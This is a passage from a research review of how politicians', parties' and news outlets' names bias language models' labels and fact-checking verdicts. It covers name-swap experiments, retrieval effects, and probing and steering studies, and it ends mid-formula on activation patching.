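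Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influence models more than people. Using the same kind of statistical analysis as the human study, they found that the Greens' name raised the models' probability of a positive label by 45.6 percentage points, about twice the increase for people.

The 13.9-point figure is an average over all the statements, including many so clear that a party name could hardly change the label. The 45.6-point figure is for a typical statement, which according to the fitted model had about a 77% chance of being labelled neutral if no party was named. A name has the most influence on vague statements like that. In fact-checking, names may have the most influence on debatable claims.

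### Three Spanish leaders and simulated readers

In the Spanish experiment, Yeste and colleagues swapped real politicians' names on 1,075 posts and measured support rather than judgments of truth. They had gpt-oss-20b play 791 invented citizens with different values, who responded to the posts without a name and with the names of Pedro Sánchez (centre-left), Alberto Núñez Feijóo (centre-right) and Santiago Abascal (radical right).

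On a scale from −1 (reject) to 1 (support), Sánchez's and Feijóo's names each lowered average support by 0.10, and Abascal's lowered it by 0.19. 65–70% of responses stayed the same, and the others moved in both directions. A net drop of 0.10 is equivalent to one response in ten falling by one step, such as from support to neutral.

The names affected support differently across the political spectrum, which the averages don't show. The researchers used a separate prompt to ask each simulated citizen for its position on the left–right scale. The table shows how each name changed support among the three groups.

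| Simulated readers | Sánchez | Feijóo | Abascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Centre | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Right | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

When gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, played readers with different politics, the left-wing readers penalised Sánchez least and the right-wing readers penalised him most. A fact-checking assistant normally isn't asked to play such a role, so these results can't predict its verdicts. They show that the model has detailed political associations with each leader's name, which might influence a verdict.

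The associations can also be out of date. Yeste and colleagues compared the simulated readers' order of preference with 48 official opinion surveys. Among right-wing Spaniards, the order matched in every survey until the end of 2024, but in only four of the 20 after that. Real right-wing voters had come to like Abascal more, while the model's knowledge cutoff is June 2024. A model's response to a politician's name may therefore reflect what people used to think, and a name-swap test may need repeating when the model or the politician's reputation changes.

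### Politicians described in a sentence

The largest experiments swapped the name of the person a sentence describes, not the name of the person who said it. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral towards the politician. A sentence saying that someone with limited means helped to solve a conflict is positive whoever that person is.

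The models nevertheless gave more positive labels to left-wing and centrist politicians and more negative ones to politicians on the right and far right. This bias appeared in all six languages tested, but it was weaker in Arabic, Chinese and Russian than in English, French and Spanish. Larger models were more biased.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, extended the method to 16 open models and added tasks on leadership, policy intentions and misconduct. They tested 984 politicians, as well as countries and companies, and collected 1.9 billion data points in total. Donald Trump had the lowest score of any politician, at −0.87, compared with +0.37 for Joe Biden and +0.55 for Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand. Politicians on the right and far right averaged −0.052, and those on the left and in the centre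 averaged +0.040.

With this much data, the direction of the bias is very certain, but the bias may still be small. The scores are in standard deviations, so they measure how far a name's result is from the average for the same sentence, relative to the spread across names. If that spread is tiny, a large score can mean almost nothing in practice.

Suppose a sentence clearly describes misconduct, and a model gives "misconduct" an average probability of 99%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across names. A politician who scores −0.87 on that sentence would get 99.09%, and the model would assign the same label for every name. To judge the practical effect, a researcher would need to know how many labels changed.

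The 2026 audit used LIAR only to check its method. Elbouanani and colleagues compared scores from 1,200 LIAR statements with scores from sentences written by an AI model and found a strong correlation, which means that the two kinds of text rank the names similarly. The correlation doesn't show which names got more "false" verdicts, and the names compared were news sources, not politicians.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares how models would vote with how real parliaments voted. It reports negative biases towards right-conservative parties, the same direction as in the sentiment results.

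### Which results carry over to verdicts

If models describe right-wing politicians less favourably, they may also be more likely to rate those politicians' claims false, because the same model does both tasks using the same associations with each name. The sentiment results are in the same direction across many models and languages, so they are unlikely to be specific to one system.

However, associations don't always carry over, even between similar tasks. In the 2026 audit, far-right politicians scored below the others on policy intentions but slightly above them on leadership. A model might associate a politician with strength, extremism and carelessness about facts, and each task would draw on a different association. When fact-checking, the model can also use information other than the speaker's reputation. If it has Oregon's trade figures, for example, it has little need to rely on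 its associations with the governor.

The true/false experiments don't show the steady tilt against the right that appears in the sentiment results. AlDahoul and Zaki found shifts in both directions, and so did Jakob and colleagues when they changed the wording. But neither study is a good test for this tilt. AlDahoul and Zaki reported how training changed the models' reactions to party labels, but not how large those reactions were afterwards, and Jakob and colleagues' political labels were unreliable.

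Researchers could give one model the same claims under the same names and ask for a sentiment label, an agreement rating and a verdict, to see whether a name affects all three in the same way. If the names that lowered sentiment also produced more "false" verdicts, the large sentiment audits would help predict which politicians a fact-checker was likely to treat unfairly. Without that evidence, the audits are a good reason to test verdicts under politicians' names, but they don't show how large the effect on verdicts would be.

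### Why party can matter for stance but not for truth

A model may be right to use a party's name when labeling a statement's position. One of the Austrian statements reads "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." From the Greens, this probably means a more welcoming policy, and from the FPÖ probably a stricter one. The wording fits either policy, so someone who knows the party may label the statement more accurately.

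Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that party names can improve labels if the model's assumptions about the parties are correct. They warn that researchers can't easily check those assumptions, which may differ between models and change with updates. Party names cause a further problem if the researcher wants to infer the party's position from the labels. If the FPÖ softened its line on immigration, a model that associates the party with hostility to immigration might still label the new statements negative, and the researcher would miss the change.

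In the sentiment experiments, by contrast, the researchers chose or wrote the sentences about politicians so that the wording alone would determine the label. If changing the name changes the model's label, the label depends on the name and not just the wording.

Fact-checking is closer to that second case once the checker knows what the claim means. Suppose the Greens and the FPÖ both say that immigration to Austria rose last year. The Greens may be welcoming the increase and the FPÖ complaining about it, so a researcher could reasonably record two different positions. But the number of immigrants is the same whoever mentions it, so both parties should get the same verdict.

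## News outlets and retrieved evidence

A news outlet can make the claim being checked, as when someone asks a chatbot whether a Fox News report is true, or it can supply evidence for checking someone else's claim. The outlet's name may affect the verdict in both cases. When outlets supply the evidence, a politician's name can also affect the verdict indirectly, by changing which documents the system finds.

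### Outlets as speakers

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Google the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no information about the site. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' rankings correlated strongly with each other (0.79 on average) but only moderately with experts' ratings (0.50). Liao and Cao reported a much better match with professional ratings (0.88), but they tested just eight outlets.

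Models' assessments of news outlets match each other more closely than they match experts' assessments, so a second chatbot is a weak check on the first. Models can also make the same mistake. Five of the nine models misidentified aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, as that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

The test for political bias used 2,683 sites with a known American political leaning. Because the experts also rated left-leaning sites higher on average, Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's. For seven of the nine models, this difference was still higher for left-leaning sites than for right-leaning ones. When the prompt told the models to identify as Republican, all nine favoured right-leaning sites, so a chatbot that adapts to its user's politics might rate the same outlets differently for different people.

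Rating an outlet is different from judging one of its stories. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the second by having models compare articles about the same news. The researchers wrote pairs of articles that reported the same news in different words, and attached the names of two outlets from a list of 60, most of them American. Twelve models, most of them small, then picked the article they judged to have higher journalistic standards. Each outlet's score was the share of its comparisons that it won.

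If names made no difference, every outlet would score about 50%. If a model had a fixed ranking and always picked the higher-ranked outlet, the scores would be spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. GPT-4.1 mini's scores had a standard deviation of 29.0 when it compared bare names, so it followed an almost perfectly fixed ranking. With articles attached, the figure fell to 18.1. The name still had a large influence, although the articles gave the model little else to base its choice on. Across the 12 models, the standard deviation with articles ranged from 4.1 to 21.1.

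The way a prompt identifies an outlet can also affect a model's choice. GPT-4.1 nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the prompt used its ordinary name, but in only 53% when the prompt used its X handle, @apfactcheck. A model that reads posts on X may therefore give an outlet less weight than it would elsewhere.

Khan and colleagues also used real coverage of 3,855 news events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The larger models tended to avoid the right-leaning outlets' articles even when the outlets' names were hidden, and showing the names increased this tendency. When the researchers swapped the names, articles from right-leaning outlets did better under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets.

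Telling the models to ignore the outlets' names barely helped, and in some cases their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets grew. The instruction began "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources". Models can still follow an instruction about what to look for. In a separate shopping task, telling GPT-4.1 nano to look for a low price raised how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48% to 70%.

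These choices probably exaggerate how much an outlet's name would affect a true/false verdict. A model that has to pick one of two articles must do so even if it would rate both as true. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, so a model with only a slight preference for one outlet would pick that outlet every time.

Dai (2025) found in *Media Source Matters More Than Content* that models recognise an outlet's political orientation almost perfectly from its name but struggle to infer it from an article's content. Park and Kim (2025) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* that an outlet's name pulled models' judgments towards its known politics, by an amount that varied with the model's family and size. A dry report on crime figures might therefore seem more conservative to a model under Fox News's name than under CNN's. This resembles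 the effect of party names on the Austrian manifesto statements. The effect concerns an article's perceived slant, and a slanted article can still be accurate.

In one experiment, labels saying who wrote a comment had almost no effect on how models rated its logic. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed news comments to 505 people and to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that a practice is right because it is traditional. The labels credited the comments to a human, an AI or both together, and the people and models rated the logic from 1 to 5.

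People rated the fallacious comments about 3.4 when the label named a human author, with or without AI assistance, and 2.4 when there was no label. The models' ratings hardly changed with the label, but they did vary between comments. Gemini, for example, averaged 3.59 for sound comments and 2.35 for fallacious ones.

However, the label "written by a human" gives much less information about credibility or politics than an outlet's name does. A fallacy is also visible in the comment itself, whereas checking a claim usually requires outside facts. Labels may matter less when the text contains everything needed to judge it. If so, supplying good evidence could reduce their effect on fact-checking systems.

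### How a politician's name changes a search

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the full study behind Stanford's report on 15 models. It describes a search system in enough detail to show where a public figure's name enters the search. The researchers built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles, which the system searches in four steps.

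1. It joins the speaker and the claim into one query, such as "John Kitzhaber claimed Oregon is the most trade-dependent state in the nation".
2. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of text as numbers, turns the query into a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists.
3. The system compares the query's list, q, with the stored list for each summary, d, by calculating cosine similarity: (q · d) / (|q| × |d|). The result is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
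4. It passes the three, six or nine most similar summaries to the model that gives the verdict. Each summary ends with PolitiFact's own verdict.

If the query names Dennis Richardson instead, its numbers change, and the ranking may change too. The similarities in this table are invented.

| Summary in the database | Query naming Kitzhaber | Query naming Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact's check of the Oregon trade claim | 0.82 | 0.74 |
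| A check of Kitzhaber on another subject | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| A check of Richardson on another subject | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| A check of someone else's claim about exports | 0.52 | 0.52 |

When each search returns three fact-checks, both include the trade check and the exports check. The third is an unrelated check of the man named in the query. If PolitiFact rated the claim in that check False, the model receives part of the speaker's track record, even though nobody decided to provide it. Prominent politicians have more old checks that can be retrieved this way because PolitiFact checks them much more often.

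A keyword search can give a name even more weight. HerO, the open fact-checking system that Bakke and Heggelund adapted, uses the standard keyword method BM25 for its first search. BM25 gives rare words more weight than common ones, roughly ln(N/n) for a word that appears in n of N documents. In a collection of 100,000 documents, a surname found in 50 of them would have a weight of ln(2,000), or 7.6, while a word such as "state", found in 40,000, would have a weight of 0.9. One mention of Kitzhaber would then count about as much as eight words like "state", so documents about him could outrank documents about trade.

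Names also help a search find earlier checks of the same claim or the context of an ambiguous claim. DeVerna and colleagues' system put the right PolitiFact summary in the top three results for 96% of claims, but they didn't run the search without names, so it isn't clear how much the names helped or how many irrelevant checks they brought in.

Retrieval also creates a problem for name-swap tests. PolitiFact's article on the Oregon claim identifies Kitzhaber as the speaker. A system asked to check the same claim attributed to Richardson might find that article and answer "false" because Richardson never said it. The researcher could then mistake a correctly detected misattribution for bias against Richardson.

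### Which outlets supply the evidence

When DeVerna and colleagues let GPT-4o search the web, 64% of its answers contained at least one link, and 46% linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. The search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini cited fact-checking sites most, followed by news outlets and government sites. According to Stanford, nearly 99% of the cited sources were rated "Generally Credible" by NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites.

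The mix of cited sources leaned left, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact. They measured this lean by which party's supporters had shared each site on Twitter, so it describes a site's audience and not necessarily its content. The models may be more likely to choose such sites, or the search engine may rank them higher. The most credible sites may also tend to have left-leaning audiences. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to see all the search results the models received, including those they didn't cite.

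Without a search tool, models may invent evidence and credit it to a real outlet. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 political statements, 160 times each. They told the models whether each statement was true and asked for supporting headlines from ten listed outlets. They then searched a news index and found nothing similar for 3,990 of the 4,096 headlines from GPT-4o mini, or for 1,795 of the 1,805 from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some may have been real headlines missing from the index, but most were probably invented.

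GPT-4o mini and Claude cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN most often, and rarely cited the three right-leaning outlets. The list included four left-leaning outlets, so a random choice would also have favoured the left slightly. Gemini named one of the ten outlets in fewer than 1% of its final answers. All three models are old, and 12 statements are too few to establish a general preference. The invented headlines are more worrying because a reader who trusts the *New York Times* may trust a verdict that wrongly cites it.

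### When sources disagree

Retrieved documents sometimes contradict each other, and a model may use their sources to decide between them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* with made-up people, buildings and organisations, so that no model could already know the facts. They wrote two tables about each, differing in one detail such as a date of birth, and asked 13 open models which detail was correct.

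The researchers measured how far naming the sources changed the probability of an answer:

source preference = P(answer, with sources named) − P(answer, with no sources named).

A model might give an answer a probability of 0.50 without sources and 0.65 when a government agency supports it and a newspaper contradicts it. The model's preference for the agency over the newspaper is then 0.15. Schuster and colleagues used 7,440 pairs of tables and presented each pair in both orders.

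Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models still usually chose one of the two details, although nothing in the tables showed which was correct.

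The preference for government agencies seems sensible for many of these details, since a civil registry, for example, should have accurate birth dates. In politics, however, a government source may also be the speaker's employer. If a newspaper's figures contradict a governor's claim about jobs, but the governor's office has published a statement supporting it, the same preference could favour the governor. An opponent out of office would have no such source. Schuster and colleagues didn't test this. They used invented newspapers and agencies so that the reputations of real ones wouldn't affect the results.

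Models could switch to a less credible source's version when it appeared more than once. A party's talking point might therefore gain an advantage if many sites copied it. Repetition is evidence only if the sources are independent, so forty newspapers that print the same agency report provide no more evidence than one.

### Whether different evidence changes the verdict

A name might change the search results without changing the verdict. Bakke and Heggelund provide some evidence on this, although they varied the slant of HerO's imaginary fact-checking articles, not the speaker. They had Llama 3.1 8B write articles that supported a claim, refuted it or gave a balanced view, and ran a separate search with each.

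Overlap is the number of documents two searches have in common divided by the number found by either. It was 0.42 for the supporting and refuting versions and 0.56 for the refuting and balanced ones. The usual summary, that half the evidence changed, counts both searches' documents together. If two searches return equally long lists with an overlap of 0.42, about 59% of each list is shared and roughly 41% is different.

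The ordinary system rated 66.8% of 500 claims "refuted". With the supporting articles, that share fell by 4 percentage points and the "supported" share rose by 4. The other two versions changed the share of each verdict by less than one point. Verdicts that changed in opposite directions would cancel out in these totals, and Bakke and Heggelund didn't report the flip rate.

One example shows how much disagreement the totals could hide. The claim was that the Republican politician Matt Gaetz belonged to a company that had to pay $75 million for hospice fraud. The correct verdict was "refuted", because the company had been sold years before the lawsuit. The refuting and balanced versions got this right. The supporting version found conflicting evidence, and the ordinary system found too little evidence to decide. The claim therefore received three different verdicts, even though the top search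 results largely overlapped.

The model also refused to write some of the supporting articles for 94 of the 500 claims, compared with five in the ordinary system. For a claim that the Trump administration had attacked the singer Billie Eilish in leaked documents, it wrote only that it was unable to verify the claim, so the system searched with that sentence instead of an article about the subject. If a model refused more often when a claim came from one politician than from another, searches for that politician's claims would be poorer. Bakke and Heggelund didn't test whether refusals depend on the speaker.

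### Does good evidence shrink the effect of a name?

In the Bayesian calculation for speakers A and B, strong evidence outweighs even a very bad track record, so retrieving evidence should reduce the effect of a speaker's name. DeVerna and colleagues show that evidence makes models much more accurate, which leaves less room for the name to change their verdicts.

They scored each model by how well it reproduced PolitiFact's six grades. For each grade, precision is the share of the model's uses of that grade that match PolitiFact, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model reproduces. These combine into

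F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and the final score is the average over the six grades.

| Model | Memory alone | Web search | Six PolitiFact summaries | Web search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but slightly lowered Gemini's score. Gemini included links in only 14 of more than 6,000 answers, so its searches may have returned little of use. These models are old, and newer ones may search better. All three did well with the summaries.

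High accuracy puts a limit on the effect of a name. Suppose a claim should get the same verdict whoever makes it. If a model gives it two different verdicts under two names, at least one must be wrong. The flip rate therefore can't exceed the two error rates added together:

flip rate ≤ error rate under name A + error rate under name B.

GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's grade for about 86% of claims when it had the summaries. If it were equally accurate after the names were swapped, at most 28% of its verdicts could change, which is twice its error rate. The true share could be close to zero. From memory alone it matched 27%, so its error rate was 73%, and doubling that sets no limit. DeVerna and colleagues didn't swap names, so their results don't show whether accuracy would stay the same.

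The high scores should also be discounted somewhat, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and a model that found the right summary could copy it without weighing any evidence. Copying it might remove the name's effect on the model, but any effect the name had on PolitiFact's journalists would remain. A better test would supply the evidence, such as the trade statistics behind the Oregon claim, without PolitiFact's verdict.

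A direct experiment would need to vary the name separately in the search and in the final prompt. Suppose a system gave these hypothetical results for the same set of claims.

| Name used in the search | Name shown to the model for the verdict | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Democrat | 40% |
| Republican | Democrat | 44% |
| Republican | Republican | 45% |

Changing the name in the search adds four percentage points, and changing it in the final prompt adds one more. Most of the effect comes from what the system finds, so improving how the model weighs evidence would do little to reduce it. Testing a fourth combination, with the Democrat in the search and the Republican in the final prompt, would show whether the two effects depend on each other.

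To find out whether evidence shrinks the effect of a name, the researcher would then repeat the final step without any documents. If changing the name moved the share of "false" verdicts by six percentage points without evidence and by one point with identical evidence, the evidence would have removed most of the effect. The claims should be new and have no published fact-checks, so that the search can't reveal who really made them.

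AlDahoul and Zaki changed the account behind a claim without giving any evidence. DeVerna and colleagues supplied evidence but kept the names fixed. Together, their results make it likely that good evidence reduces the effect of a name, but neither study measured the reduction.

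## How the effect arises in training and inside the model

The simplest explanation for a name's effect on a verdict is that models learn which judgements tend to appear near which names in news, commentary and fact-checks. If "misleading" often appears near one senator's name, a model becomes slightly more likely to answer "False" to any claim attributed to that senator. Like a speaker's track record, this association affects the verdict most when the evidence is weak.

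### Names in the training text

Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, found strong associations with politicians' first names in GPT-2, an early language model trained on web pages. Given only the word "Donald", the largest version gave "Trump" a 70.8% probability of coming next. Even after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", the probability was 34.1%. Its continuations of "Donald is a" scored 0.55 for negative sentiment, compared with an average of 0.33 for all the names tested. GPT-2's predecessor, which was trained on fiction, never completed a newsmaker's surname from the first name alone.

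Further training could strengthen or weaken the effect of these names. Shwartz and colleagues asked models questions about two people and then swapped the names. One version of the RoBERTa model, trained on a reading-comprehension task, changed 9.8% of its answers on average, and 34.6% when one of the names was Hillary. Another version, trained on a task that uses names generically, changed 2.5% on average.

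A name might also help a model retrieve a particular fact-check from its training text. If that text included PolitiFact's page on Kitzhaber's trade claim, his name could help the model retrieve PolitiFact's verdict, while Richardson's name might not. The model could then rate the claim differently for the two men even if it had no general tendency to rate either man's claims as false. Researchers can rule this out by testing claims that nobody had fact-checked when the model was trained.

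Training can also affect whose statements a model treats as true. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements that linked made-up aliases to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters, which stood for its source. Statements from one source always agreed with the rest of the training data, and statements from the other never did.

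The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources. Afterward, the model more often answered questions as if a statement were true when it came from the reliable source, though the difference was small. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with invented news sources.

If a politician's statements often contradict the rest of the training text, a model might learn less from that politician's other statements. A name-swap test wouldn't detect this, because the model would rate those statements as less credible under every name and in the blind condition.

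### Activations, directions and steering

Researchers can try to trace how a name affects a verdict by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A language model holds a list of thousands of numbers for each word or part of a word, and updates that list at each of a series of layers. The final list determines the probabilities of the next word.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for posts by cooks and (1, 2) for posts by executives. Subtracting the executives' average from the cooks' average gives (2, −1), the "direction" from executive to cook. A researcher can add (2, −1) to the activations for an executive's post, which is called steering, and see whether "False" becomes more likely.

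Another tool is a probe, a simple formula that predicts something about the text, such as the author's job, from the activations. An accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Steering tests whether that information affects the answer.

Probes can predict a politician's ideology from the activations their name produces in a language model. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave three small models prompts such as "In 2019, [name] said that", using the names of 552 American lawmakers. The best probes' predictions had a correlation of about 0.85 with the lawmakers' positions on a liberal–conservative scale based on their votes. The same probes predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. Steering the models along the directions the probes identified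 made their essays more liberal or more conservative, but the researchers didn't test true/false verdicts.

A model's activations can contain more political information than its answers do. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked directly, the model correctly named the author's party for 64.4% of tweets. Given a random tweet from each party, a probe of the model's activations identified the Republican one about 93.5% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the model had information it didn't use in its answers.

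In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam compared the model before and after post-training. After training, its scores along the partisan direction on 84 prompts covered less than a quarter of their earlier range, and its text became balanced. Tam concludes that training left the partisan information in place but cut its connection to what the model writes.

The connection must partly remain, because steering the trained model in the earlier experiment still changed its text. When steered to the right, it completed "Medicare for All would" with an attack on the policy and an invented quotation from a Republican congressman. Balanced essays are also weak evidence about verdicts, because an essay can present both sides, whereas a fact-checker often has to choose "True" or "False".

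### Posters' jobs and the training recipe

AlDahoul and Zaki traced how information about a speaker affects a model's true/false answer, using jobs instead of politicians' names. To test whether post-training makes models doubt people in lower-status jobs, they showed six model families 1,792 PolitiFact claims as social-media posts with randomly generated profiles. The lower-status posters were service workers and manual labourers, and the higher-status ones were accountants, executives and physicians.

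For each model, they calculated a job gap, which is positive if the model gives "False" a higher probability when the poster has a lower-status job. They then subtracted the gap before post-training from the gap afterwards. The percentage points in the table are approximate and apply to claims that the model rates about equally likely to be true or false.

| Model | Post-training | Change in job gap (probit) | In percentage points |
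|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | Meta's | −0.002 | −0.1 |
| Tülu-3 70B | Tülu-3, an openly published recipe | +0.021 | +0.8 |
| OLMo-2 32B | based on Tülu-3 | +0.023 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B | each developer's own | +0.003 to +0.012 | +0.1 to +0.5 |

Only the two increases from the Tülu-3 recipe were clearly larger than the changes in the models' reactions to irrelevant details. Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B started from the same base model, so the difference between them must come from post-training. The party-label shifts in the same study, however, seemed to depend on the base model.

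The other recipes might still produce a smaller effect. One of the last three models changed by 0.012, more than half as much as Tülu-3 70B, although the change wasn't distinguishable from zero. Gemma failed the positive control with one of the two profile formats, so its result isn't evidence for or against the effect.

The increase in OLMo-2 was 0.043 on a first set of 1,000 claims and 0.033 on 792 new ones. It was 0.023 when AlDahoul and Zaki combined the two sets and gave the posters new details. Estimates often shrink like this when researchers choose an effect to follow up because it first looked large. On the 792 new claims, the increase was similar whether the higher-status posters were physicians, accountants or executives. It also appeared on claims unrelated to health, so physicians' medical expertise doesn't fully explain it.

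### From a poster's job to a verdict

AlDahoul and Zaki then looked inside OLMo-2 32B. They wrote four versions of each poster that differed only in the job, such as "line cook" or "CPA at a regional firm". Probes could identify the job almost perfectly before and after post-training. They could also identify the poster's star sign almost perfectly, so this accuracy doesn't show that the job affected the verdict.

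To test whether it did, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between lower-status and higher-status jobs just before the model answered. They called this the status direction. They then steered the model along this direction on claims they hadn't used to calculate it. Since any disturbance to the activations might change the answer, they compared the results with those from random directions of the same length.

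The first test, on 400 claims, narrowly failed the standard the researchers had set in advance. The status direction's strongest effect was 2.79 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions, but the strongest random direction reached 2.81. The results also suggested something the researchers hadn't been looking for, which was that pushing towards lower status made "True" more likely before post-training and "False" more likely afterwards.

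They therefore wrote down specific predictions, including which layers should show the reversal, and tested them on 400 new claims. All the predictions held. The table gives these results in probit units.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Job gap in the model's answers | −0.009 | +0.014 |
| Effect of steering by one typical job difference | −0.009 | +0.011 |

For evenly balanced claims, the model went from favouring lower-status posters by about 0.4 percentage points to disfavouring them by about 0.5. Steering had about the same effect as changing the job in the text, which suggests that this one direction accounts for most of the job's influence.

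The researchers also calculated a truth direction from the difference between false and true claims. Before post-training, the status direction pointed partly away from falsehood, with a cosine similarity of −0.24. This tendency disappeared after the first stage of post-training, in which the model trained on example conversations, although the status direction stayed fairly similar. The model had as much information about the job as before, but training changed how that information affected its answer.

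The job gap had already reversed after the first stage of training. Later training, which teaches a model to prefer some replies to others, roughly doubled the effect of steering but added little to the job gap.

The model's probabilities shifted during post-training from slight leniency toward lower-status posters to slight suspicion of them. The verdicts alone would make post-training look like an improvement. Only about 2% of verdicts differed between lower-status and higher-status versions of a poster. Those differences favoured lower-status posters by a net 0.9 percentage points before post-training and by 0.1 afterwards, which could be chance.

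AlDahoul and Zaki searched the 866,138 example conversations for a cause and didn't find one. Lower-status jobs appeared in 0.4% of users' messages and professional jobs in 3.1%. The conversations contained only 57 claims attributed to someone in a lower-status job and 809 attributed to a professional, mostly in reading exercises. They also searched using the model's activations and found no collection of conversations that paired lower-status jobs with doubtful replies, though this method was unreliable on long conversations.

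The researchers suspect the effect comes from many small influences. Retraining the model without particular conversations would test whether those conversations are responsible. If the researchers are right, developers couldn't rule out a bias about speakers just by searching the training data for obvious examples.

### Seven commercial models

AlDahoul and Zaki's October 2026 test of seven commercial models also varied the poster's job, using the 800 claims from the OLMo-2 study. The table shows the results for the six models that rated, from 0 to 100, how likely each claim was to be false. A positive number means that a model rated claims from lower-status posters as more likely to be false.

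| Model | Job gap in rating points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.14 | −0.42 to +0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.12 | −0.36 to +0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.62 | −0.95 to −0.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.71 | −1.45 to −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.20 | −0.67 to +0.28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.08 | −0.44 to +0.60 |

The gap in GPT-4o's probability of "False" was −0.024 probit units, or about one percentage point in favour of lower-status posters. None of the seven models significantly favoured higher-status posters. After correction for multiple testing, only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured lower-status posters.

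All seven models passed the positive control on the same measures, so they were using the profiles. The test was also sensitive enough to be informative for most models. If a rating point roughly equals a percentage point, OLMo-2's final gap would be about half a point. Gemini's interval includes a gap that large, but the intervals for the other five models in the table don't.

The companies haven't released the base versions of these models, so AlDahoul and Zaki couldn't tell whether post-training had removed a bias against lower-status posters or the bias had never existed.

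### What happens when the masthead changes

Liao and Cao found a far larger effect when they changed the outlet's name at the top of screenshots of six non-political articles, but they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether the source was credible, not whether a claim was true. They measured the log-odds of "Yes" over "No", ln(P(Yes) / P(No)), which is zero when the two answers are equally likely.

The average score ranged from −4.59 log-odds for the *National Enquirer* to +6.32 for the *New York Times*, a difference of 10.91. Counting only "Yes" and "No" answers, the probability of "Yes" rose from about 1% to 99.8%. The scores had a correlation of 0.88 with professional ratings, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only eight outlets (95% interval 0.26 to 1.00).

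Page design explains little of this range. With no masthead, a broadsheet layout scored only about one log-odds unit higher than a tabloid one. Showing outlets' logos without their names produced a range of 7.08.

The researchers also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named sources and public records, and the other used anonymous sources and sensational language.

| | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
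|---|---|---|
| High-credibility outlets | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Low-credibility outlets | −1.00 | −4.21 |

Changing the outlet moved the score by nearly 6 log-odds, compared with just over 3 for changing the sourcing. The model could detect good sourcing. When Liao and Cao asked it whether the article cited specific sources, its answer depended on the article and hardly at all on the outlet.

To find where in the model the outlet's name took effect, they used a method called activation patching. They ran the model on a *National Enquirer* page but replaced its activations at one layer with those from an identical article under the *Daily Mail*'s name. They then calculated how far the score moved towards the *Daily Mail*'s:

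transfer = (patched score − *Enquirer* score) / (*Daily Mail* score − *Enquirer* score).

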